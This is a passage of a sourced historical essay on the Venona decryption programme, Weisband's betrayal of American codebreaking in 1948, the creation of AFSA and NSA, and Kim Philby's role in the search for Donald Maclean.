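Wenger's own organization had concluded in an internal memorandum that the changes were probably a "normal development" that the Soviets could have made without specific knowledge of American or British successes. It added that the Soviets might have moved faster because of what they could observe from outside. The Navy's October study also found no clear evidence of a leak and described the changes as reasonable security measures.

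There was a good case for this view. *Candle in the Dark* (Davis, 2017) reports that by 1948 Arlington Hall's analysts were noticing continuing, all-round improvements in Soviet communications security. Vogel writes that the long-distance landlines connecting Berlin to the rest of Europe were back in service in 1946, and that Soviet headquarters in Germany and Austria moved from radio to landlines around the time of Black Friday. Any competent security officer would have preferred guarded cables to radio, which foreigners could intercept.

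The August order is also compatible with a warning from a spy. An army that trusted its ciphers would have had less reason to take enciphered messages in particular off the air. But an enemy can learn an army's organization and movements from its radio traffic even without reading the messages, so the order does not prove that Moscow knew its ciphers were broken.

Frank Rowlett, who ran operations at Arlington Hall, wrote in 1965 that an immediate investigation had formally concluded that Soviet security staff acted on their own after they "realized the inherent weakness" of their cipher practice. Rowlett, Carter Clarke and others did not believe this and thought there had probably been a penetration. Benson could not find any record of the inquiry, so the only source for its conclusion is Rowlett's recollection, written seventeen years after the event.

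Those who favoured an innocent explanation did not know that a KGB agent was working in the Soviet section. The Navy's analysts could tell from Soviet messages that a cipher had changed, but not why. Their failure to find clear evidence of a leak is therefore weak evidence that there was none. By April 1950, when the FBI brought news of Weisband, Wenger was saying that he too had feared a leak.

The board referred the question to its security committee, which decided on 21 December 1948 to assume that the Soviets had penetrated the programme. The committee never established that they had. It reported on 11 January 1949 that nobody could positively determine why the Soviets had changed their security measures, but that leaks could have been the reason. The board approved a directive three days later.

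Under the directive, each agency had to separate people working on different fields of codebreaking, as far as it could without seriously harming the work. Progress reports on different fields had to be separate. A security clearance would no longer entitle its holder to see intelligence from every field or to learn how the codebreakers had obtained it. In April GCHQ agreed to separate nearly all Soviet work from everything else.

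These sensible rules addressed some of the ways Weisband had learned about the work. They would not by themselves have kept him away from Soviet messages, because he already belonged to the Soviet section. He stayed on the staff for another sixteen months.

### What the KGB wrote about Weisband's material

The best evidence that Weisband was responsible is a KGB memorandum that came to light in the 1990s, which Benson and Schindler quote at length. In it, KGB officers wrote that over one year Weisband had supplied many very valuable documents about American work on Soviet ciphers and on unenciphered Soviet messages. From these they learned that the Americans had important information about where Soviet forces were stationed, how much various industries could produce, and Soviet work on atomic energy. They wrote that Soviet security then took "a number of defensive measures", which made the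 American codebreakers less effective and considerably reduced the amount they could read.

Benson and Schindler date the memorandum to 1948, but early 1949 seems more likely. Weisband resumed contact with the KGB only in February 1948, so a year's worth of documents would extend into 1949. By then the officers could also look back on a year of changes. The passage closely resembles the entry on Weisband in the KGB's March 1949 plan for its Washington agents.

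The memorandum is the only known statement by Soviet officials that they acted on Weisband's information, and it supports NSA's claims about how much the codebreakers had been learning. But the officials had an obvious interest in crediting their own agent. The memorandum names no ciphers or dates and does not discuss what the Soviet armed forces might have changed anyway. It also describes a considerable reduction in American codebreaking, whereas American historians describe a total loss of the major systems.

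Weisband's request in July 1948 also suggests that his reports caused the changes. He feared that the changes would expose him, so he probably thought his reports were causing them, and he was in a good position to see which systems Arlington Hall was losing. But he could not see how Moscow made its decisions, and a long-planned Soviet improvement would have looked much the same to him.

The timing is more persuasive. The codebreakers made much of their progress on current Soviet systems while Weisband was probably out of contact with the KGB, and the losses began within about five months of his return. This could be a coincidence, since the Soviet armed forces were improving their security anyway, but that is unlikely.

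Five months is also rather short for a large army to design, produce and distribute new ciphers. The Soviets may therefore have had replacements ready, or nearly ready, and introduced them sooner because of what Weisband told them. If so, both the Navy's analysts and Hayes were partly right. No available document confirms this, but it would explain why the changes looked like an orderly programme and still came so soon after Weisband's first deliveries.

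Cecil Phillips tried to assess the damage one system at a time for Benson's history. For one system, whose name NSA still withholds, he did not think Weisband or any other source could have had much direct effect on the cipher. He thought Weisband might have contributed to a later change to the system, in October 1949, because up to 20 people had been working on it in an open area that Weisband could enter. Phillips was almost certain that Weisband had translated many of the messages in another system.

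The history also mentions an innocent explanation that cannot be ruled out for messages enciphered with pads. A clerk might have finished one batch of pads and started another that was already in the safe. To the Americans, this would have looked the same as an emergency issue of new pads.

In 1995 Benson concluded that nobody could "absolutely" attribute any of the changes to Weisband, but he had little doubt that Weisband played a part in the losses of 1948. NSA has written that Weisband "probably" alerted the Soviets. By 2003 Benson and Schindler considered his guilt obvious, partly because he was the only known Soviet agent inside American codebreaking between 1945 and 1950. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because in the same paper they mention another Army codebreaking officer who was apparently a KGB agent until 1945. Since that officer is still unidentified, he or she could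 have stayed longer.

Philby reached Washington more than a year after the losses began, though some accounts of Black Friday also blame him. Weisband's reports very likely caused or hastened at least some of the changes. Nobody has shown that the reports caused every change, and it is impossible to say how long the systems would have stayed readable without him.

### Telegrams without ciphers

The loss soon affected how the Americans used their staff. During 1948 the number of American cryptanalysts working on Soviet systems fell from 269 to 256, while the total staff on the Soviet problem grew by more than half. Some of the cryptanalysts had only backlogs to clear. The number of language specialists more than doubled and was soon almost as large as the number of cryptanalysts.

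Many of the new linguists worked on plain-language traffic, the telegrams that Soviet ministries, factories and research institutes sent without a cipher. The Soviet Union had secure landlines between its major cities, but they did not reach much of Siberia, Central Asia or the far north, where the civil telegraph network relied on high-frequency radio. New arms factories and atomic sites had to use the same network, and foreign stations thousands of miles away could pick up the signals. The Soviets had strict rules about what people could put in an open telegram, but not everyone followed them.

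The telegrams came over teleprinter links that could carry several messages at once, so the Americans needed special equipment to separate and print them. The Army and Navy pooled $200,000 to develop it and set up an assembly line in the basement of the cafeteria building at Arlington Hall. Reception was often bad, so linguists had to work out missing letters from their knowledge of the subject.

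A single telegram rarely revealed much, so analysts had to collect names, addresses and job titles from thousands of them and work out which factory reported to which ministry. From January 1948 they published many of these details on five-by-eight-inch cards. The results covered aircraft, shipbuilding, munitions, the labour camps and, most importantly, the atomic programme. Oliver Kirby later called plain language "the greatest, continuous thing that we ever invented".

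The American plain-language effort was already expanding when enciphered military traffic was lost in 1948, although Davis writes that it became a major effort only then. The loss made the plain-language telegrams more important. Arlington Hall had 16 Russian linguists working on them in December 1947 and added an average of eight a month throughout 1948. GCHQ had been working on such telegrams as a separate subject since September 1946. In April 1948 it proposed a joint effort, which the two countries agreed to at a conference in London that July.

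Weisband knew about this work too, from his post in the unit that scanned the telegrams, and the KGB memorandum mentions it explicitly. Yet the telegrams remained useful for several more years and dwindled only in the early 1950s, around the time the Soviets introduced new teleprinters. Even after an agent had reported this weakness, Moscow needed much longer to fix it than to change a military cipher, because it did not have enough landlines.

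The codebreakers could also still do traffic analysis, which means studying who sends messages to whom, when and how often, without reading them. If one station regularly calls ten others, for example, it may be their headquarters. In July 1948 GCHQ concluded from Morse signals in the Black Sea that the Soviet navy was holding an exercise with five major surface units, up to nine submarines and five air units. By the end of the year, Washington could learn about some Soviet flights in Europe within a few hours of their being scheduled.

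None of this replaced the lost ciphers. Traffic analysis could show that units were moving but usually not what their commanders intended. Telegrams from factories revealed a good deal about Soviet industry but little about the Soviet leadership. According to the National Security Archive, NSA could not solve high-level Soviet cipher systems again for almost thirty years.

### Would the lost ciphers have warned of the Korean War?

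North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and Washington had no warning. Benson and Schindler present the surprise as a painful consequence of losing the Soviet ciphers. Stalin had approved the invasion, and the Soviet Union had equipped the North Korean army, so Soviet military messages might have revealed some of the preparations.

The Americans might not have foreseen the invasion of South Korea even if Weisband had never betrayed their work. Orders to the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang would presumably have gone in a diplomatic cipher protected by one-time pads, which the Americans almost certainly could not have read by then anyway. Messages about arms deliveries might have been easier to read, but they would not necessarily have shown that an invasion was coming, let alone when. The Americans would also have needed to intercept the right messages and have somebody looking for signs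 of war in Korea.

American stations collected few North Korean signals before the Korean War. NSA's *SIGINT and the Pusan Perimeter* reports that none did so until April 1949, when one collected some by accident while listening to an unidentified network that used Soviet procedures. The station's material did not reach analysts in Washington until a year later. On 21 April 1950 they assigned one listening position in Japan to North Korea, and a second followed before the end of June. The two positions had collected about 200 messages when the war began.

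The codebreakers missed the invasion partly because they had neglected North Korea's communications, which they could have collected despite Weisband's betrayal. Once they paid attention, they made rapid progress and read North Korean ciphers for most of the war's first year. The North Koreans switched to one-time pads in the summer of 1951, when Weisband had been out of his job for a year.

China's entry into the war in the autumn of 1950 also surprised Washington, although this time the codebreakers had provided useful information. According to NSA's *SIGINT Against the Chinese*, analysts described the movement of 70,000 Chinese troops in May and June. On 17 July they reported that China's best combat force might be preparing to move either to Manchuria, which borders Korea, or against Taiwan, and in September they reported that two armies had moved to Manchuria. American leaders ignored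 or misread this evidence, and they might have done the same with a decrypted Soviet message about North Korea.

The loss of the Soviet ciphers left Washington with much less information when the Korean War began. A senior CIA official called this period "the dark ages for communications intelligence". But no evidence shows that the missing messages contained a warning.

### From three agencies to one

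By the autumn of 1948 the United States had three military codebreaking organizations, because the new Air Force had set up its own alongside those of the Army and Navy. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, had already ordered a study of whether to combine their work. Admiral Earl Stone chaired the study board, which first met on 25 August 1948. Its members argued about cost and duplication. Some also thought that one central attack on Soviet ciphers made more sense than several separate ones, since the Soviets controlled those ciphers centrally.

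The Stone Board began work almost three months before the supervisory board discussed the losses, and its main subject was how to organize codebreaking, so it was not simply a response to Black Friday. In December it delivered a majority report and a dissenting one, which did not settle the dispute. Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, decided in favour of a joint agency, and the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA) was established on 20 May 1949.

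AFSA had a director, staff and a large part of the work, but it lacked real control over the three services. *The Korean War*, an NSA article, explains that AFSA had too little legal authority and money to direct American codebreaking, and that its requests for more money or staff failed. When the war began in 1950, AFSA had already inherited the damaged Soviet programme and most of its staff. It had also inherited Weisband, who remained until that May.

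The failures in Korea made reform more urgent. President Truman's administration appointed a committee under George Brownell, a New York lawyer, which recommended a truly unified codebreaking agency. Truman accepted the recommendation in October 1952, and NSA replaced AFSA the following month. Benson and Schindler trace this decision to both the war and the loss of the Soviet ciphers. The loss probably strengthened the case for change, but the services had been fighting over central control since before Black Friday, and AFSA's weakness would have been a problem even if no spy had worked there.

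The reorganization did little for security in the meantime. By 1952, four years had passed since the ciphers began to disappear, and two since the FBI had named a Soviet agent on the staff. Yet a review that year found that the agencies had hardly carried out the security recommendations of 1948, partly because of feuds within the intelligence services. They had adopted the principle that each employee should know only what the job required and had agreed with the British to separate Soviet work from the rest, but most of the recommended changes had not been put into practice.

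## 1949 to 1951: Kim Philby and the search for a British spy

In some of the wartime cables that Gardner's group was still reading, the KGB's Washington office had copied out British diplomatic telegrams. British and American officials took more than two years to identify the source as Donald Maclean. Kim Philby, one of the officials helping with the search from October 1949, had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s and very probably already knew that the source was Maclean.

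Philby was one of five Soviet agents who had studied at Cambridge, along with Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. He joined MI6 early in the war, and in 1944 its chief, Stewart Menzies, put him in charge of work against Soviet espionage. He moved to Turkey at the end of 1946. By 1949 some people saw him as a future head of the service, according to Coldspur's *Dick White's Devilish Plot*, a long essay based largely on MI5 files, from the same website as *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*. In his new job in Washington, he was mainly to work with the CIA, including on a joint attempt to overthrow Albania's communist government, but he also had a part in the Venona investigations.

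### What Philby could read

In late September 1949, before Philby left London, the MI6 counter-intelligence officer Maurice Oldfield told him that decrypted cables showed that a spy had worked at the embassy in 1944 and 1945.

In Washington, Philby took over from Peter Dwyer, who had been getting translations from Lamphere at the FBI and sometimes directly from Arlington Hall. Philip Howse, the GCHQ cryptanalyst at Arlington Hall, sent his headquarters a numbered series of reports marked with his initials, PH. Benson found that Howse had sent copies of at least three of them to Dwyer. Carter Clarke approved the first of these, in April 1949. Howse addressed the third to Dwyer on 29 November, after Philby had arrived. Benson presumes that Philby could read everything in Dwyer's file.

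On 21 April 1950 Howse began XY, a new series of translations and commentary for GCHQ, and Philby received it from the first issue. By 1 June 1951 the series had reached at least number 29, about one report a fortnight.

Philby therefore had little need to visit Arlington Hall and rarely did. Gardner remembered only a couple of meetings, at which he told Philby about recent progress and Philby had nothing to say in return. Oliver Kirby met Philby several times and went to his house at least once. Lamphere later wrote that he had doubted Philby was an active spy, because Philby had spent so little time trying to win him over. Philby had little reason to try, though, because he was already receiving the translations as part of his job.

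Moscow had learned of the codebreakers' work from Weisband in 1948. Philby saw little of the cryptanalysis, but he could tell the KGB which of its old messages the codebreakers had read, which cover names they had found and whom the investigators suspected. Benson found no reason to think that Philby and Weisband ever met.

### "Material G"

In 1947 Gardner found references to "Material G" in messages from the KGB's Washington office. He thought at first that G might be a class of information. The messages appeared to quote documents, and Arlington Hall was more interested in obtaining the originals to help with bookbreaking than in finding out who had supplied them. Benson considers this priority reasonable.

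By 1 February 1949, when Gardner wrote a short paper on Material G, the codebreakers had established that the documents were British Foreign Office telegrams. He suggested three explanations for the letter G. It might label a category of material, but he had found no Material A or Material B. It might stand for Lord Halifax, the wartime ambassador, because Russian has no letter H and often uses G instead. Or it might be the first letter of the real name or cover name of the person giving the telegrams to the KGB. Officials soon settled on the last explanation and started looking for a spy.

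In London, MI5 expected to run the investigation, but the Foreign Office, MI6 and GCHQ all wanted a say in it. Throughout 1949 the investigators collected lists of embassy staff and checked almost nobody except secretaries and cipher clerks. They also considered Alexander Halpern and Cedric Belfrage, who had both worked for British intelligence in the United States during the war. Belfrage later confessed to spying, but the investigators ruled him out of this case because he had not been in Washington when the telegrams leaked.

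### Philby recalls an old defector

On 19 November 1949, a few weeks after he arrived, Philby sent a memorandum to Robert Mackenzie, the embassy's security officer. It summarized what Walter Krivitsky, a defector from Soviet intelligence, had told the British in 1940 about a Soviet spy in the Foreign Office. MI5's man in Washington, Geoffrey Patterson, took up the idea enthusiastically. Officials in London replied coolly that they had already considered it, but George Carey Foster, the Foreign Office's security officer, drew up a shortlist of six diplomats, including Maclean, who matched Krivitsky's description and had been posted to Washington.

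Philby directed attention from clerks to diplomats, which seems strange because the spy, Maclean, was a diplomat and Philby's friend. Coldspur thinks Philby had concluded that Maclean was doomed and wanted to distance himself. The move may also have been less risky than it appears, because Krivitsky's statements were already in British files and somebody else could have made the connection at any time. Philby got the credit for making it first.

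The shortlist did not speed up the search. On 31 January 1950 Dick White, who was in charge of counter-espionage at MI5, suggested to a meeting of officials that they drop the case unless dramatic new evidence appeared. In a report on 16 February he argued that there were too many staff to check and proposed handing the matter to the FBI. The Foreign Office objected in March and threatened to take over the investigation, so White gave way.

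Coldspur attributes White's proposal to a fear of scandal, because MI5 was also trying to explain why it had failed to catch Klaus Fuchs. This is possible, but the evidence is mostly the timing. Whatever his motive, White came closer than Philby did to stopping the search for Maclean.

### One man under several names

In August 1950 Carolyn Gray, an AFSA analyst who worked alongside Katurah McDonald, recovered two new passages. One mentioned Churchill's personal telegrams to and from Roosevelt. In the other, the KGB reported that G. had been "entrusted with deciphering a confidential telegram" from Churchill to Roosevelt. This made clear that G. was a person, and Gray's colleagues immediately suspected that he was also the source of Material G. On 11 August AFSA sent the British both passages and told them of this suspicion.

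The codebreakers had already seen the man's full cover name without recognizing him. It was HOMER, which in Russian is GOMER, and one clerk had spelled it with an extra M. Gardner's summary of October 1951, which Benson quotes, and the British files together give this picture:

| Name in the cable | KGB message | What it contained | When analysts read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material G | Washington to Moscow, 1945 | British diplomatic telegrams | From 1947 |
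| HOMER | New York to Moscow, 5 September 1944 | News that Roosevelt and Churchill would meet in Quebec | Partly in 1947–48 |
| G. | Cable with the Churchill passages | Work on Churchill's telegrams | August 1950 |
| GOMMER | New York to Moscow, 28 June 1944 | A meeting with a KGB officer, and a pregnant wife in New York | Wife probably by March 1951 |
| HOMER | New York to Moscow, 7 September 1944 | A summary of British and American occupation plans | Name not until spring 1951 |

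Gardner wrote that nothing in the message of 5 September 1944 had suggested a connection with the Washington material from 1945. On 30 March 1951 Howse proposed to GCHQ that G., HOMER and GOMMER were the same man. If so, G. had been in New York in June 1944. NSA has since released the cable from that month under the title "A KGB meeting with Donald Maclean".

The date when the investigators learned about the wife is less clear. Nigel West, a historian of British intelligence, writes that Wilfred Bodsworth and a colleague at GCHQ read enough of the June message on 31 March to identify Maclean. They learned that the agent was visiting New York, where his wife was living with her mother until the birth. But Coldspur also mentions evidence from early March about visits to the wife, and references to her from August 1950.

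Coldspur doubts the official sequence, asking why anyone needed Howse's suggestion if the June cable already described the agent's wife. It was probably needed because the cover names differed. The British telegrams came from G., while the cable about the wife concerned GOMMER. Until Howse connected the two, GOMMER could have been any contact of the KGB's New York office. Investigators could then look for an embassy official who had seen Churchill's telegrams and whose pregnant wife had been in New York in June 1944, a description that fitted Maclean.

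The investigators' actions between August 1950 and March 1951 are harder to defend. They knew the spy had handled some of the most secret messages of the war, yet on 28 March MI5 and the Foreign Office were still discussing a report that listed several dozen embassy employees, including junior staff. The word "deciphering" may have misled them, since it suggested a cipher clerk at least as much as a diplomat.

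Philby heard about Howse's suggestion almost immediately. On 31 March Patterson wrote to London that he and Philby had already discussed it with Lamphere. Philby probably got the news through ordinary cooperation. Howse had been sending material directly to Dwyer since 1949, at least once with Clarke's approval, and Benson notes that Gardner kept Lamphere informed about these arrangements. Coldspur instead suspects that Howse was leaking information to Patterson without GCHQ's knowledge.

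### Five weeks with a suspect

On 2 April somebody in Washington telegraphed Menzies to argue that HOMER was the spy Krivitsky had described. The telegram in the file is unsigned, but Coldspur attributes it to Philby. Mackenzie favoured another of the six diplomats, Paul Gore-Booth, partly because Gore-Booth had been to Eton and Oxford, as Krivitsky had said of the Foreign Office spy. His name also had more letters in common with GOMER.

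On 12 April Arthur Martin of MI5 told Patterson that Maclean was the leading suspect. According to the files' formal chronology, the authorities accepted on 17 April that Maclean was HOMER. They did not arrest him, because they could not use the decrypts in court and needed a confession or proof that he was still meeting a Soviet contact. Maclean was by then back in London, where MI5 put him under surveillance and the Foreign Office kept secret papers from him.

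They were also worried about the FBI. If they told its director, J. Edgar Hoover, that they had found the spy, the news might leak before they questioned Maclean. But if they did not tell him, Lamphere might work it out and accuse them of concealment. So they pretended the investigation was less advanced than it was and let the FBI think several suspects remained. White later distinguished the "real and notional aspects of the case". Mackenzie wanted to keep up the pretence, but Patterson and Philby disagreed.

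By 15 May the officials had provisionally planned to question Maclean on 8 June and to tell the FBI the day before. They then postponed the interview to 18 June because his wife was about to have a baby. Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, meant to be in Washington at the time to placate Hoover. Herbert Morrison, the Foreign Secretary, approved the interrogation on 25 May. That evening Maclean and Guy Burgess left the country through Southampton.

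The authorities had left Maclean free for more than five weeks after they accepted that he was HOMER. If they had questioned him in April, a warning would have had much less time to reach him. They could not know that Philby was following the case from the inside. They delayed mainly to protect relations with the FBI and to improve their chances of a confession, which gave the KGB time to arrange an escape.

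### How the warning reached London

Burgess had been working at the British embassy in Washington since 1950 and lodging in Philby's house. Coldspur's *Kim Philby in 1951* describes him as the intermediary between Philby and Philby's Soviet handler. The other essay places the handler in New York and names him as Makeyev, citing notes that the defector Vasili Mitrokhin made from KGB archives.

Philby gave a more dramatic account in his memoir, *My Silent War*, claiming that Burgess had deliberately got himself sent home to help Maclean escape. Virginia police stopped Burgess for speeding three times in one day, the state's governor complained, and the ambassador sent him back to London.

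The dates make this story unlikely. Burgess committed the speeding offences on 1 March, four weeks before Howse connected G. with HOMER. The ambassador did not order him home until 14 April, and he reached Britain only on 7 May. He could have gone sooner by asking to leave, and nobody could be sure that speeding would get him recalled. Philby also had a much faster route to Moscow through Makeyev. In his memoir, Philby may have presented an unplanned recall as a planned one.

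Benson states that Philby did tip off Burgess and Maclean. Philby knew about the connection between the cover names by 31 March and presumably knew by mid-April that Maclean was the main suspect. On 17 May the KGB sent its London office instructions for the two men's escape. It thought Maclean was too nervous to travel alone. The men fled on 25 May, the same day Morrison gave his approval, but that approval cannot have prompted the plan because the instructions had been sent eight days earlier.

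Maclean had his own reasons to be afraid. He could see that secret papers were no longer reaching him, and he may have noticed that MI5 was following him. Burgess could also tell him what Philby knew. MI5 saw the two men meet shortly before they fled, according to its description of the files on their release (MI5, 2015). Officials suspected at the time that somebody had warned them. Coldspur's unproven theory is that the real helper was inside MI5. It seems very likely that Philby told the KGB Maclean was about to be exposed, but it is less certain who told Maclean and when.

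The newer British files are of limited help here. The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* counts 21 files on Philby in the MI5 release of January 2025. Reuters' *Secret UK files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released* (2025) reported that one of the papers is an incomplete six-page confession. Philby confessed in Beirut in 1963, shortly before he fled to Moscow, when he had good reason to admit as little as possible, so his confession is weak evidence for the exact route of a message in 1951. The title of Coldspur's critical bulletin on the release, *Not the Kim Philby Personal File*, also suggests that the record is incomplete. The files MI5 released in October 2015 reveal far more about the search for HOMER.

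### Philby's recall

Burgess's flight ruined Philby, who worked for MI6 in Washington, because Burgess had just left Philby's house. Burgess had not been a suspect in the case before he fled, and if Maclean had gone alone, few people would have connected his escape with Philby.

Philby and Patterson went to see Lamphere at FBI headquarters soon after the disappearance. On 4 June Philby sent London a memorandum about things Burgess had done that now looked suspicious. Two days later a visiting British official gave him a letter in which Jack Easton, a senior MI6 officer, told him that a formal recall was coming. Philby was in London by about 10 June. White questioned him there, but he admitted nothing.

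On 8 June Admiral Stone, the director of AFSA, asked the FBI whether Burgess had also had access to the decrypts. But his agency still had Philby on the distribution list for an issue of the XY series dated 2 July, about three weeks after he had left.

The dates show that MI6 recalled Philby before the CIA could demand it, though many accounts credit Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the CIA, with removing him. Philby had already left when Martin reached Washington and, on 13 June, gave Lamphere a seven-point memorandum about Philby's communist past. Coldspur uses this memorandum to argue that White was secretly trying to turn American suspicion on MI6 and away from MI5's own failures.

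*Kim Philby in 1951* also dates the start of MI5's investigation of Philby to April, after the agency had identified Maclean. White later maintained he had not suspected Philby until Burgess fled. If the earlier date is right, Philby kept receiving translations for several weeks while MI5 compiled a dossier on him.

In *Deceiving the Deceivers* (2004), S. J. Hamrick went much further, arguing that White knew about all three men and used them to feed Moscow false information about Western nuclear strength. Coldspur rejects this, partly because the MI5 files contradict it. Coldspur also points out that nobody running such a deception would have let a known Soviet agent read Venona, because he could tell Moscow which of its messages the codebreakers had read.

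### STANLEY

Philby also had to worry about cables that related to him. Britain had kept very little wartime Soviet traffic, but its Radio Security Service had happened to record the Soviet embassy's radio link with Moscow in September 1945. That month Igor Gouzenko, the GRU cipher clerk, defected in Ottawa, and the KGB's London office sent Moscow urgent reports about it.

According to Benson's reconstruction, Gouzenko left the Soviet embassy on 5 September and made a statement to the Canadian police on the 7th. The next day William Stephenson, the head of MI6 in the Western Hemisphere, told Menzies. The KGB's London office sent long, urgent messages to Moscow on the 11th and 14th. These are unreadable, but on the 17th Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, replied that he had checked an agent's report on "the events in Canada" with the GRU and confirmed that "STANLEY's information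 does correspond to the facts".

STANLEY was Philby. The message did not name him, but an investigator could have worked out who he was. STANLEY had learned about a very secret defection within days of Menzies hearing of it, and Moscow's London office had met him the week before 18 September. Few people in London fitted that description, and the officer in charge of MI6's work on Soviet espionage was an obvious candidate. In other messages, Moscow told its London office to take special care when meeting "S." and discussed how to protect its "valuable" agents. One of these messages contained the cover names STANLEY, HICKS (Burgess) and JOHNSON.

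The codebreakers eventually read parts of about 25 Moscow messages from that month. Some of this work was under way while Philby was in Washington. Benson thinks Philby could have learned that the messages shared key pages with others on file, and that analysts would therefore probably read them sooner or later. He may also have known that the analysts had recovered the name JOHNSON.

Benson also lists a tentative reading of the name KIM, in a message of 19 September, among the material Philby saw. In the later translation, Moscow asked London to hurry with its reply about "the conclusion about 'KIM'". Benson thinks a KGB officer might have used Philby's real nickname by accident. Geoffrey Sudbury, a GCHQ analyst who worked on Venona for years, did not believe this KIM was Philby. The message number also suggests that Moscow had first raised the matter before Gouzenko defected. But Philby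 could not have known whether analysts would decide that KIM was him, and seeing his nickname in a decrypt must have alarmed him.

Analysts seem to have recovered the name STANLEY only in late September 1951, three months after Philby's recall. GCHQ issued its first translation of the message with all three cover names in October 1952, then reissued it eight times. In a report from October 1955, Gardner, by then working at GCHQ, was still wondering how STANLEY had known about Gouzenko. He also mentioned that a member of parliament had just asked the Prime Minister about Philby's "dubious third man activities", and he reminded his colleagues of Philby's nickname. While Gardner was at GCHQ, MI5 asked to meet him about Philby. The decrypts were leading towards Philby, but he had already lost his access because of his friendship with Burgess.

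### What Moscow could do with his warnings

Philby did not save Fuchs. The FBI had identified Fuchs from the cables by late August 1949, and Benson considers Philby's arrival in October too late to help. The British did not arrest Fuchs until 2 February 1950, which left time for a warning, but Philby may not have had a quick way to report during those months. Burgess was still in London in January 1950, so he could not yet have been acting as Philby's courier to New York. Fuchs stayed at his post and confessed, which makes it unlikely that anyone warned him.

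It is uncertain whether Philby warned the KGB about Julius Rosenberg's network. Lamphere did not name Rosenberg as the probable ANTENNA until 27 June 1950, so before then Philby could not have reported that the FBI had identified Rosenberg from the cables. But he could have reported that the codebreakers were reading messages about ANTENNA. That would have been enough to warn the KGB, which knew ANTENNA was Rosenberg.

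The KGB tried to get members of the network out. David Greenglass testified that Rosenberg had urged him to leave the country after Fuchs's arrest and had later given him $5,000 for the journey. Greenglass stayed, but Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two engineers in the network, fled in the summer of 1950 and later worked in the Soviet Union. The KGB had enough reason to act without any word from Philby, because newspapers had reported the arrests of Fuchs in February and Harry Gold in May, and the KGB knew that Gold had been a courier for both Fuchs and Greenglass.

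The cables were already on file, so Philby's reports could at best help the KGB guess which agents the codebreakers would find next. The KGB could then tell those agents to flee or break off contact.

Maclean, the one agent Philby probably helped to save, escaped questioning and a possible trial. He was of little further use as a spy, because the Foreign Office was already withholding secret papers from him. His escape ended Philby's access to the translations, through which the KGB had regularly learned which of its agents the Americans and the British were looking for.

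## 1951 to 2026: the later work, its secrecy and the release of the records

Philby's recall in June 1951 ended the KGB's regular access to the translations, but work on the cables continued for another 29 years. Exposure did the work little harm because, as Benson points out, Moscow could not get its messages back. Gardner and his colleagues needed only two old messages that shared a page of key, and the Americans already had copies of both. A single warning can shut out codebreakers who work on current traffic, because they need the other side to keep making the same mistakes, and one probably did so with the Soviet military ciphers in 1948.

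### New breaks into old messages

Until 1952 nobody could read the GRU's messages. The analysts had found reused key in the trade and KGB traffic by predicting how messages would open, but they did not know how GRU clerks began theirs. In 1949 and 1950 Richard Leibler, a mathematician and former Navy codebreaker, had done theoretical work that Charles Condray used in 1952 to propose an attack on messages with unknown openings. Hugh Gingerich implemented the attack on a computer, which found reused key in the GRU's messages.

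NSA withheld nearly all of the first ten pages of the chapter on the 1950s in Benson's internal history, but it released a caption crediting Leibler with a new approach. The general principle of testing whether two messages share key is public, however. If they use different key, subtracting one message from the other leaves random digits, and any particular four-digit difference will turn up about once in 10,000 times. If they share key, the key cancels out and leaves the difference between two code texts, which is not random. Suppose one code group makes up 2 per cent of each text. Both texts will have it in the same position about 4 times in 10,000, and each time the difference will be 0000, so that difference will be at least four times as common as chance would make it. A page of key covers only 60 to 75 code groups, too few for this to show up by eye. The analyst needs a computer to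 score every difference by how likely it is, for an enormous number of pairs of messages.

The Washington office of the GRU exchanged several thousand messages with Moscow between 1941 and 1945, but the codebreakers could read only about fifty, which dealt with routine matters such as visits to factories. They also read about fifty from New York, all from 1943, which were about espionage. The London messages were more informative, and the codebreakers read about 260 of them, from 1940–41 and 1945–47, including reports on the Blitz and on British preparations for a German invasion. One from August 1941 was about renewing contact with Klaus Fuchs, but he had confessed two years before anyone could read GRU traffic.

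The break into the older KGB codebook in December 1953 let the analysts work on earlier messages. By June 1954 they were working on messages from 1943 and even 1942, and testing those from 1941 with little success. The FBI's biggest Venona case at that point was a nationwide search for MER, later ALBERT, the KGB's senior illegal in the United States. He was the "Bill" to whom Bentley had reported Currie's warning. His real name was Iskhak Akhmerov, and he had gone home years earlier. In one of the older messages, from May 1943, MER reported on a source who had been in the company of Roosevelt and Churchill, but the analysts never identified that source.

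The cipher system of the GRU's naval counterpart remained unbroken until 1957, when British analysts found the first reused key. They and the Americans eventually read about 300 messages between Washington and Moscow, all but a few of them from 1943. Fourteen concerned a woman with the cover name SALLY, whom the service landed in San Francisco from a Soviet freighter that year to live under a false identity. The FBI later learned that she was an Australian-born Soviet citizen who had been known as Edna Patterson and had suddenly left the United States in 1956.

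In the 1960s the codebreakers also obtained KGB and GRU messages that Sweden had collected between 1940 and 1945, partly by tapping the Great Northern telegraph cable, which had carried some of the traffic between New York and Moscow. The Swedish copies filled some of the gaps in the American files from the early 1940s and gave the analysts more messages to test for matches. They also included traffic between Sweden and Moscow, of which the codebreakers eventually read more than 450 messages. Philby could not have warned Moscow about this collection, because the codebreakers obtained it long after he had lost his access.

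### A dwindling group

By 1954 the group that produced the translations at NSA had only 12 people. It had no clerks, supposedly for security reasons, so Gardner and Geoffrey Sudbury of GCHQ did their own typing. Katurah McDonald, who ran the group, resigned in July after ten years of work on the cables. Gardner had once been under orders not to tell her what the messages said. He gave a speech at her farewell lunch, and she told him she might have stayed if she had realized how important her work was.

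Lamphere left the FBI around the same time, and the Bureau's interest declined. Most of the messages were at least ten years old, and Benson heard that full-time work on them did little for an agent's career. In January 1957 the FBI arrested Jack Soble, a KGB agent who appears in the cables. The next month, Howard Vincent of GCHQ noted that nobody from the Bureau had visited the codebreakers since November. He hoped someone would eventually explain what part Venona had played and provide "a morale booster".

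By then Western counter-intelligence depended mainly on defectors. The CIA used the translations to check what former KGB and GRU officers remembered, so old cables were useful even when they did not lead to new suspects. According to Benson and Warner, Venona contributed to only one of the big American spy cases of 1957, presumably Soble's.

According to a GCHQ report of August 1958, analysts had matched 3,116 KGB messages but could issue translations of only 1,266, because a match did not always produce a useful text. They had found 653 cover names in the messages between the United States and Moscow but had identified only 222, including those of Soviet intelligence officers.

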